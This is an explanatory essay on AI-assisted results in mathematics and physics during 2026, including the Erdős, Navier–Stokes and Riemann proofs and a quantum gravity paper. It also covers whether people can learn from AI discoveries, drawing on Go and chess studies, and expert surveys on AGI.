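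OpenAI came to the unit distance problem while testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's Codex tool to improve the writing. Outside mathematicians checked the proof by reading it. Nine of them published a shorter version with their own comments in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

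Their comments explain why people had missed the idea. The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole and *i* is the square root of −1. Number theorists know many richer number systems, each with a "degree" that measures its complexity. The natural way to generalise the grid is to pick one system and take more and more points from it. Sawin shows that this gives essentially the same count as Erdős's grid whichever system one picks, so there seemed to be no reason to try a sequence of them. The model instead fixed the range from which it took points and let the degree of the system grow. This required an infinite sequence of suitable systems, which number theorists had already constructed for other purposes.

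Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had once looked for a counterexample. He considered increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often leads nowhere. According to Bloom, a person would have needed time to spend on the problem, a serious wish to disprove something Erdős believed, faith in other number systems, and enough specialist knowledge to see that existing theory could complete the disproof. Most people who worked on the problem had probably been trying to prove the conjecture.

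### A fluid that speeds up without limit

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids. For a fluid of constant density,

∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* = −∇*p* + ν∇²*u* + *f*

where *u* is the velocity, *p* is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity and *f* is any outside force per unit of mass. The open question was whether a flow that starts smoothly can speed up without limit in a finite time. No real fluid can do this, so if a solution does, the equations have stopped describing the fluid. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, for each of which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars.

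OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved the problem. On 1 September 2026, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all those still open. They divided copies of the model into groups of agents, and asked some groups to prove that flows always stay smooth and others to prove that they can break down. Nearly 100 agents surprised the staff by settling an easier question, about fluids without viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from the other prize problems, showed them this result, and used Codex to share each group's best insights with the others. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the start, and GPT-6 Astra took 17 more hours to write and check it in Lean. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed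 by credit controversy* (2026), executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The solution is a vortex that spirals inward, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks. Several terms in the equation grow without limit, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force *f* stays smooth. The versions of the official problem that ask for a breakdown allow such a force, so OpenAI solved the problem as written. But Scientific American reports that many experts imagine the problem without a force, and it is unclear whether the method can work without one.

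### Who deserved the credit

Twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had announced similar breakdowns for three related sets of equations, including the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. They had worked with both Claude and OpenAI's models. In a public statement, Buckmaster credits the basic ideas to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had produced breakdowns using rough forces. He and Alpöge extended the approach to smooth forces, with much help from the models.

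Buckmaster questioned how independently OpenAI had reached its proof. He says OpenAI first told him that its model had been given only the problem statement, and that he learned only during a call that a team had been directing the work. He had been putting his drafts into Codex throughout the project, and says he got no answer when he asked again whether OpenAI had trained on them. The route through a smooth force also made him suspicious, because he knew of almost nobody else pursuing it. He adds that he has not seen OpenAI's proof, does not know whether it used his data and is not accusing anyone.

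OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. The company thinks it unlikely, but can't rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts over the previous two months could not have influenced the system in any way. There was also a dispute about authorship. Buckmaster says that OpenAI proposed that he alone write a paper presenting its Navier–Stokes result, and that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI wanted Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, removed as an author. Buckmaster declined. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck denies trying to strip Alpöge of credit for his own work, and has apologised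 for one remark.

The agents could have reached the shared route innocently, because the official problem mentions a smooth force in the two versions that ask for a breakdown, and OpenAI gave those versions to some of its agents. Their result for fluids without viscosity also needed no force, so they can't simply have copied it from Buckmaster and Alpöge, whose version needed one. But the agents could search a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. The rumour also helped, even though it was wrong about what Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved, because it gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on problems that had gone unsolved for decades.

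### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when *s* is greater than 1, and which mathematicians extend to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. The positions of these zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their expected frequency. The standard estimate, for example, is that there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion. If the hypothesis is true, this estimate can be wrong by at most about 1.1 million. (The actual error is about 38,000.)

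Mathematicians had known since the nineteenth century that the zeros lie within 1/2 of the line. Aaronson (2026) mentions in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had already reduced this bound to 3/8. Alpöge and Claude then reduced it to zero. VentureBeat reports that their work took roughly six weeks, whereas Torres describes months of repeated attempts. Alpöge wrote that he had discovered the proof "working with Claude", which does not specify how much each contributed.

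The first release had about 175,000 files of Lean code and no conventional paper, so checking it was very different from checking the Erdős disproof. To confirm that the code stated the right theorem, the checkers compared it with the version of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. They also ran the proof through several independent kernels and confirmed that it used only Lean's standard axioms, since adding an axiom could have amounted to assuming the answer. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length.

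The proof's most obvious contribution is the answer itself. Yates points out that mathematicians had proved hundreds of results that assumed the Riemann hypothesis was true, and that all of them now hold unconditionally. Until people understand the proof, it is harder to say whether it also contains a new method or concept.

People do not always check the results. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture that certain polynomials are much harder to compute than others. VentureBeat reports that Claude wrote the accompanying paper and that, according to the paper, only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements match the claims in ordinary language.

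### The cheapest network

Suppose a company wants to connect several towns by cable and knows the cost of each of *m* possible links. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every town. An algorithm has to look at every link at least once, so the best possible running time is proportional to *m*, which is called linear time.

*Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* describes how close people had come to a linear-time algorithm that makes no random choices. David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan reached linear time with an algorithm that does make random choices. Bernard Chazelle's algorithm makes none, but its running time is proportional to *m* × α, where α grows so slowly that it never exceeds 4 for any network that could exist. Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran then found an algorithm that they proved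 was as fast as possible, up to a constant factor, but they could not determine how fast that was.

In November 2026, *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) showed how to find a minimum spanning tree in linear time without random choices. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers as writing that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", namely GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers verified, simplified and clarified the work. We have only their word for this division of labour, but their account is more credible than a company's account of its own model, because they gave up credit they could have claimed.

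The new algorithm will save hardly any time in practice. If it works only by comparing costs, as Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm does, it implies that theirs already took linear time. The new algorithm is valuable because it settles whether the problem can be solved in linear time, and because its method may solve other problems.

### A theory that Lean cannot settle

Physicists have no accepted quantum theory of gravity. When they treat gravity as small ripples on a fixed background, their calculations produce infinities that they cannot remove within the theory. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, posted a paper proposing a way around this problem. VentureBeat reports that he worked with GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens.

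Chandrasekaran (2026), in *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone*, starts from a "causal diamond", the region of spacetime that signals from one event can reach in time to pass on to a later event. He solves some of Einstein's equations on the diamond's boundary and then applies quantum rules to the data that remain. He also defines a "gravitational clock", which measures how long light takes to get from near the diamond's earliest point to its widest surface. Gravitational waves delay the light, so an upper limit on the clock also limits the area of that surface and the amount of radiation. From this he argues that a diamond of limited size has only finitely many independent quantum states. He then derives the accepted formula for the entropy of a black hole,

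*S* = *A* / (4*Għ*)

where *A* is the area of its horizon, *G* is Newton's gravitational constant, *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and the units make the other constants equal to 1. He also claims to recover Einstein's equations at low energies.

The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim replied the next day in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026). He thinks the classical part of the work looks sound but makes three main objections to the rest.

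- The entropy calculation does not count a black hole's microscopic states. It depends on the claim that there are finitely many states, and the proof of that claim assumes something equivalent to it.
- The theory should give the same physics whatever coordinates one uses. The paper takes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies all its axioms.
- The argument for recovering Einstein's equations relies on a mathematical object, the Hamiltonian operator, that the paper never constructs.

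Oppenheim also asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this kind of theory. They found 21, and judged that the paper solved one, sidestepped seven, assumed away six and did not mention the other seven. He did not check every detail of their work, and he has a rival theory.

Mogni (2026), in *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"*, supports the first objection with a more technical argument. Chandrasekaran's argument requires a certain quantity to be finite, and Mogni finds that it is finite only if the number of states already is. He also shows that in a simplified version of the theory, the lowest possible clock reading rises without limit as the radiation is described in finer detail. No state would then fit under any upper limit, so the diamond would have no states. The full theory might avoid this, so Mogni concludes that Chandrasekaran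 has not established his claims, but does not show that they are false.

Someone could translate the argument about finitely many states into Lean, which would reject it if it has the gap that Mogni describes. But Lean can't check whether the axioms describe the real world. Checking that would require a prediction that differs from those of other theories and an experiment to test it, and experiments on quantum gravity are extremely difficult. The paper therefore falls well short of what Deutsch had in mind when he told Altman that solving quantum gravity would make a model an AGI.

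AI has produced more secure results in physics when working within an accepted theory. For OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons*, researchers gave GPT-5.2 Pro a finished paper about gluons, the particles that hold atomic nuclei together, and asked for the corresponding calculation for gravity. The model found it using a theorem about networks. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, worked on the old problem of defining the standard theory of particles on a grid of points. VentureBeat reports that Craig supplied a strategy and GPT-6 Astra led the detailed proof, supported by Lean code. Craig calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

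### The attempts that fail

These cases show that AI systems can produce results that many capable people had tried and failed to find, but they show little about how often the systems fail. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the Erdős disproof, points out that such a success does not reveal all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, observes that the best results AI had produced by itself came from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them.

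In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems on which nobody had made much progress for at least a decade. Bloom rated them above the Erdős disproof, according to SiliconANGLE. The company said each solution had cost less than $2,000, but Willison noticed that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The real cost per solution would be up to $4,000 if it had tried 20 problems, and up to $200,000 if it had tried 1,000.

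One success is enough to show that a system can create new knowledge, but the failures count against its efficiency, which is Thomas's measure of intelligence. OpenAI released its own proof of Valiant's conjecture on the same day as Anthropic, which suggests that the successes are not rare flukes. Aaronson reports that the two proofs give different bounds on how hard the polynomials are to compute, so one is not just a copy of the other.

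It is just as hard for outsiders to measure how much humans steered the work. Humans probably steered least in the Erdős disproof, where the model worked in one attempt and OpenAI published a shortened record of its reasoning. For Navier–Stokes, the staff decided which problems to drop and which results to share. The head of a large laboratory does roughly the same, and these decisions can determine whether a project succeeds even if the person making them contributes none of the mathematics.

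### Do the systems only recombine known ideas?

A common objection is that AI systems only recombine ideas from their training data. The Erdős disproof is a good test of this because experts have studied both the proof and the model's reasoning. Alon and colleagues say the argument "relies crucially" on ideas traceable, at least in retrospect, to three earlier groups of mathematicians. Wood believes a team with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if it had spent as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the proof. She also complains that the model's paper did not properly cite the earlier work.

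Others put more weight on what the model added. Arul Shankar thinks the paper shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas", and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan has called the result a real conceptual advance. Tsimerman warns that people are always tempted to call a finished proof obvious. The idea of letting the degree grow also seems useful beyond this problem, since *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026) cites the nine mathematicians' paper in disproving another well-known conjecture.

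Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests a way to make the disagreement more precise. He would measure the difficulty of a proof by how much help an expert would need to reconstruct it, roughly as

2ᵏ + *t*

where *k* is the length in bits of the shortest sufficient set of hints, and *t* is the time the expert then needs. The first term is 2ᵏ because someone without the hints could try every possible set of that length. There are about a thousand sets of 10 bits but about a trillion of 40, so persistence can replace insight only when the necessary hints are short.

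For the Erdős problem, the hints needed to find the proof might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise the grid to other number systems, and to let the degree of those systems grow. Gowers guessed that these hints are fairly short in total, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof of a related conjecture, which introduced several surprising ideas, would need a much longer set. A system that knows nearly all of mathematics and can spend time on approaches that fail would have an advantage on proofs that need only short hints. But he also expected AI to soon solve many problems whose solutions would be hard to discount in this way.

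In October, OpenAI released 372 results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who has spent much of her career on the conjecture, read the proof that night, and Aaronson (2026) published her first impressions in *The Mathocalypse*. She found the proof horribly written, but said that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a way of encoding information) instead of using either of the two she would have expected. If that impression holds up, the claim that AI systems only recombine known ideas is wrong.

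Much of this work can still fairly be described as recombining existing ideas, as can most mathematics by people. None of these results has yet given mathematics or physics a new framework comparable to calculus or general relativity, and people had posed all the mathematical problems long before a model solved them.

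## Whether others can learn from what AI discovers

Two weeks after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, few mathematicians doubted it, but the field had learned very little from it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding". Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, could not tell from the 166-page paper which parts were important, which were routine, or how the idea might apply elsewhere. He thought the paper could help the field after serious rewriting.

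The answer alone is of little use to engineers, because no real fluid speeds up without limit. Buckmaster hoped that a deeper understanding of the equations would provide "a new toolkit to understand complicated solutions to fluids", which could improve models of turbulence and of the lift on aircraft. If nobody can get that toolkit out of the proof, most of the expected benefit is missing. Buckmaster called OpenAI's paper terribly written, but he admitted his own, which he had rushed out with a lot of help from AI, was not very well written either. Some of the poor writing evidently came from the race to publish.

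### What people know about the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof was even harder to learn from, because Alpöge released a four-page note and no paper. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026) reports that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, by his own account, and did not want to post an enormous unreadable document. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the proof's length as about 60,000 pages. Kevin Buzzard, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

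Volunteers soon began to map the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that only one of the roughly 175,000 files contained comments. The final argument needs just 6.6 percent of the code, and the rest builds the tools for it, including established theories that nobody had added to Lean's library. Deleting unused code would have shortened the whole by only about 8 percent, so Sernau and his collaborators had to rewrite it. They produced a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and an edition for readers with about 300,000 lines, documentation and a guide.

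The first accounts in ordinary mathematical language appeared within ten days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo directed Claude, Codex and Gemini in writing a 265-page guide. Fukui notes that the guide reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses but does not prove them. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University had Claude draft a 73-page account that lists the steps it accepts without proof. So by the end of November mathematicians could follow the outline of the argument, but nobody had published a complete proof that a person could read and check.

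Some proofs by people have taken far longer than two weeks to work through. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in three short papers in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians spent several years writing long accounts that checked his arguments and filled in the details. The early difficulty with the Riemann proof is therefore weak evidence that it contains nothing to learn.

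### Does a proof have to give understanding?

De Toffoli and Duede think the problem is more basic than bad writing. For most of history, they argue, someone who wanted to prove a theorem had to grasp the ideas that make it true, and could then pass those ideas on. Such a proof also gives readers reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone, because they can in principle check it themselves. In their view, a proof has to be intelligible and shareable and give people insight. They reject formal proof as the ideal, though many people regard it that way because a machine can check every step.

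There is a good reply to the part of this argument that concerns trust. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) argues that even when a proof is too long for anyone to read, people can gain mathematical knowledge from it by running a proof-checking program whose workings they understand. Anyone with a suitable computer can do this with the Riemann proof, so they need not take the Lean community's word for it. But they will then know only that the theorem is true, not why it is true.

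Weatherall and Wolfson also argue, in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. The four-colour theorem says that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring regions differ. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of it turned out to be wrong, but it was still valuable because later mathematicians kept using his method of swapping colours along a chain of regions.

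Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's successful 1976 proof is a hard case for De Toffoli and Duede. Appel and Haken drew up a finite list of arrangements of regions, showed that every map must contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that none could occur in a smallest counterexample. People can understand this strategy, but nobody could check all the cases by hand. Fukui recounts that other mathematicians found a simpler computer proof in 1997 and that Georges Gonthier completed a formal one in 2005. Mathematicians now call the result a theorem, although they still have no proof that a person can check without a computer. William Thurston wrote in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about whether it was correct and reflected a continuing desire for understanding.

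The classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite symmetries, is a different kind of test because people wrote the proof. It takes up about 15,000 pages, in hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors. They announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one case remained open until 2004, when Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith settled it in more than 1,200 pages. No referee ever read the whole proof. Reading it at ten pages a day would take about four years, compared with sixteen for the 60,000 pages of the Riemann proof. Mathematicians who want to show that all finite simple groups have some property often check each type on the list without having read the proof that the list is complete.

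Length alone therefore doesn't separate the classification from the Riemann proof. A more important difference is that the specialists who wrote the classification each understood their own part and could answer questions about it. If a proof only has to be intelligible to a community as a whole, the classification qualifies, but hardly anyone can check it without trusting others. The four-colour proof meets even this looser standard only if a computer may do some of the checking.

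It seems better to say that all of these are proofs, but that some explain much more than others. This fits how mathematicians behave. The mathematician Emily Riehl told Science Friday that when a proof does not explain something deep, mathematicians look for another that does, and that people get almost as much praise for reproving old theorems as for proving new ones.

Intelligible proofs can also be wrong. Alessandro Masullo's 940-page claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, appeared on the same day that Alpöge released his code. About ninety people and their coding agents translated it into Lean. McBurnett reports that they found 293 statements false as printed and a crucial step equivalent to the hypothesis.

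Formalising a proof can even be a way to understand it. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, argues this in Proofs and Prompts' *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026). Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, found a gap in his long paper on magic squares this way. A reviewer had advised him to put the argument into Lean. When he did so with the help of AI agents, he had to state one step as a separate claim, and then saw that he had never proved it. But a person learns this way only by taking part. If an AI system formalises a proof by itself, its owners may learn only that the proof works.

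### Digesting proofs

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) wants mathematicians to put more effort into what happens after someone has found a proof. He starts from the goal of solving as many problems as possible and expands it into five stages. Someone has to find a proof, verify it, and explain it clearly. Other mathematicians then have to accept it and use it in their own work. Finally, the result has to enter the textbooks, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He calls the later stages proof digestion and considers the last the most valuable.

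AI has so far sped up the first two stages far more than the others, so proofs pile up. OpenAI's October release alone contained 722 manuscripts, which would take a mathematician nearly fourteen years at a week each. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call the release "industrial pollution of the mathematical ecosystem" because it uses up the limited attention of the people who could tell which results matter. They had argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that a theorem becomes established when people read it, criticise it and use it. That describes digestion well, but their prediction that automated proofs will remain "dead logical artifacts" looks too pessimistic, because mathematicians had already built on the proof that disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances.

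Tao thinks AI has a mixed record of explaining proofs. Its grammar is nearly flawless, but it often explains trivial steps at length and covers the new idea too quickly, or even obscures it. He also thinks writing can be too smooth. When people find a step difficult, their writing usually shows it, perhaps through an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and this tells readers where to slow down. Tao recalls struggling through Jean Bourgain's papers when he was young and coming to understand how Bourgain thought. But Tao was an exceptional reader, and others may have given up.

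He suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. A proof that nobody can explain would then count as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. His proposal is more modest than De Toffoli and Duede's, and easier to defend, because he accepts that the theorem is true and says only that there is more work to do.

*AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) proposes that groups with more AI solutions than they can digest pass them to interested specialists, who would work out which ideas are new, publish what they manage to understand, and give talks about it.

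### Go players after AlphaGo

Board games offer better measurements of what people learn from machines, because millions of moves are on record and a program can grade each one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. For each move, they had the program KataGo simulate 10,000 ways the game could go, and compared the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's best move. The quality of play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and similar programs became available in 2017.

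The researchers also identified the first new move in each game, the one that made its sequence differ from every earlier game on record. This move should come later as records accumulate, but after 2016 it began to come earlier. Before AlphaGo, these new moves scored 0.61 points lower than familiar moves on the researchers' quality index, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and new ones by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09.

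The players must have learned something more general than the program's moves, because memorisation can't explain all of their improvement. The researchers found that the 60 percent of moves that differed from the program's choice had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, even though almost every game has by then reached a position nobody has seen before. So had the replies players made just after an opponent departed from the program's recommendations.

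These comparisons do not prove that the programs caused the improvement, because other things may have changed around 2017. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides better evidence. Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. People have still learned only part of what the programs can do. According to *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, no human player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185.

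### Teaching chess champions

Go players worked out for themselves what to learn from the machines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find particular ideas inside AlphaZero, a program that had learned chess by playing against itself, and teach them to people. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the line of play it chose from worse lines it had considered, and treated each pattern as a possible concept.

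They then tested whether a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn each concept from examples and apply it to new positions, which eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. They also dropped 27.1 percent of the remainder because these could be described about as well, or better, in terms of human games. Finally, they gave puzzles based on the surviving concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster solved one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

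| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened the enemy king enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas, but the combination surprised the players.

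The result is encouraging but rests on very few people. Scores improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, so the improvement may have come from an easier second set or from players getting used to looking for strange moves. A puzzle counted as solved if the player chose the same move as AlphaZero. Because the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable, the study shows that people can learn some of what AlphaZero knows but doesn't establish how much they can learn.

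### When a strategy spreads

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 1,155 people and a simpler task (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2026). Players made ten moves through a network in which each link won or lost points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A learning program found it in less than five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. People tend to avoid losses, and only one of 600 people in all-human groups discovered this strategy.

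In another 15 groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were copies of the program. The players in the next four generations were all human. Each saw the scores of some of the previous generation's players and chose one to learn from, without knowing which were machines. In nine of the 15 groups, people were still using the strategy in the last generation. About 30 to 50 percent of the people in each later generation also described it in writing, although the machines had only demonstrated it.

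The strategy was easy to pass on because it fits in a sentence, and the scores showed at once that it worked. Brinkmann and colleagues think both conditions are important, as is a third, that people would be unlikely to make the discovery by themselves. Their example of people not learning from a machine is AlphaFold, whose predictions have not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. The Riemann proof is also hard to pass on, but unlike AlphaFold's predictions, it is an argument that people can examine step by step.

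### Must the learners be human?

If the test is whether others can learn from a discovery, it matters whether other machines count. AI systems can already use one another's results. A theorem in Lean is available to any system that can read its statement, and McBurnett reports that within ten days of the Riemann proof the company Axiom had extended the method to a stronger version of the hypothesis for whole families of number systems. (The extension depends for now on three published theorems that Axiom has not formalised.)

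Of the two uses, only extending a proof's method clearly involves learning from the proof. A system can cite a theorem knowing only that it is true, as many mathematicians do with the classification of finite simple groups. To extend a method, a person or system has to work out which parts of the old argument still hold in the new setting. Schut and colleagues' weaker version of AlphaZero also learned in this fuller sense. After training on a small set of examples of a concept, it did as well on new examples as AlphaZero had done after 10,000 to 250,000 further rounds of self-play training.

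Philosophers disagree about what mathematical understanding is, and this affects the objection that machines can't really learn from a proof because they don't understand anything. Boston Review mentions two proposals, that understanding means reconstructing the plan behind a proof, or that it means having the abilities needed to reason successfully. A machine could meet the second, and experimenters could test whether it did by giving it variations on the original problem.

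If we judge a system's intelligence by whether others can learn from its discoveries, those others should not have to be people. Otherwise its intelligence would depend on our limits, and it could count as less intelligent for discovering something too difficult for us. But if we are asking whether AI is advancing human knowledge, only human learners count, so a proof that only other AI systems can learn from could be evidence of intelligence without advancing human knowledge.

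Machines may also benefit when proofs are rewritten to be easier to understand. Tao points out that the models learned their mathematics from textbooks and theories that people had spent centuries rewriting. A model would probably learn less from a thousand unedited proofs than from a good book based on them, although nobody has tested this yet.

### Explaining as a separate skill

Explaining a discovery to others seems to be a separate skill from making it. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas and left most of them without proofs, but people don't consider him less intelligent for it. AlphaGo and AlphaZero could not explain anything in words, but people learned from their moves. A badly written proof is therefore poor evidence that the system that wrote it lacks intelligence.

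Unlike with those programs, people can ask language models for an explanation. Tao mentions a controlled trial in which mathematicians supplied ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and experts graded the answers of four AI systems for correctness and exposition. For seven of the problems, at least one answer was essentially flawless or needed only minor changes. AI systems from May 2026 or earlier could therefore write acceptable proofs at least some of the time. However, mathematicians had already solved these problems, and it is much harder to explain an argument that no expert has yet understood.

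Explanations are also evidence of what a system knows. Deutsch and Thomas want an intelligent system to create explanatory knowledge, and a proof that emerged from thousands of agents trying different approaches might not involve any. If a model can say which step is essential, why earlier attempts failed, and what would change if an assumption were dropped, it probably has more than a chain of valid steps. Someone would have to check those answers against the mathematics, since a model can produce a plausible account of any proof. The model that explains a proof may also differ from the one that found it, as with the guides to the Riemann proof.

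Researchers could measure how good the explanations are by adapting the design of the chess study. They would first give number theorists problems that require the ideas in the Riemann proof. Some would then study a model's explanation and others only the documented code, before both groups tried new problems. If the first group did much better, the model would have taught them something. If it did not, the model might still understand the proof but explain it badly, as many good mathematicians do.

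## What experts conclude about current systems

Surveys of experts are usually about when AGI will arrive or which methods will lead to it, so they show only indirectly what experts think of current systems. Individual researchers have judged current systems more directly, and much of their disagreement comes from applying different criteria.

### Surveys

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 AI researchers. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI. Systems then were much weaker than today's and could solve hardly any of the puzzles in the second version of ARC-AGI. It is hard to say whether the respondents were right, because developers have since not only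 scaled up their models but also trained them to reason for longer and to work in teams of agents, which may or may not count as a new approach.

Aguilera Briones cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Jobs consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be fairly close. The 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended on how the questions were worded as well as on what researchers knew about the technology.

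A more recent survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a system on the market that meets two conditions:

- It outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.
- It costs at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

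Panelists estimated the chance that more than half of them would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert said 80 percent and gave 2050 as the median year if that agreement occurs. Someone who gave exactly those answers would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, also said 80 percent, with a median year of 2047.

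These dates are late partly because the definition is demanding. A system that fell short in even one occupation would not qualify, and one that did qualify might exist for some time before most of the panel agreed that it did. But the panel also underestimated how fast models were improving. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could do this for tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes, up from an hour and a half in April.

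None of these surveys asked whether AGI already exists. *Position: Agentic AI System Is a Foreseeable Pathway to AGI* (2026) says that very few researchers firmly claim it does, and *Position: Hippocampal Explicit Memory Is the Cornerstone for AGI* (2026) calls this a minority view. Both statements are impressions rather than counts, and both predate the results of September to November.

### The argument that AGI is here

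In February 2026 the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen argued in Nature that current language models are already AGI. They want to judge machines by the kind of evidence we accept for people. We infer that a colleague understands something from what the colleague says and does, without looking inside their head.

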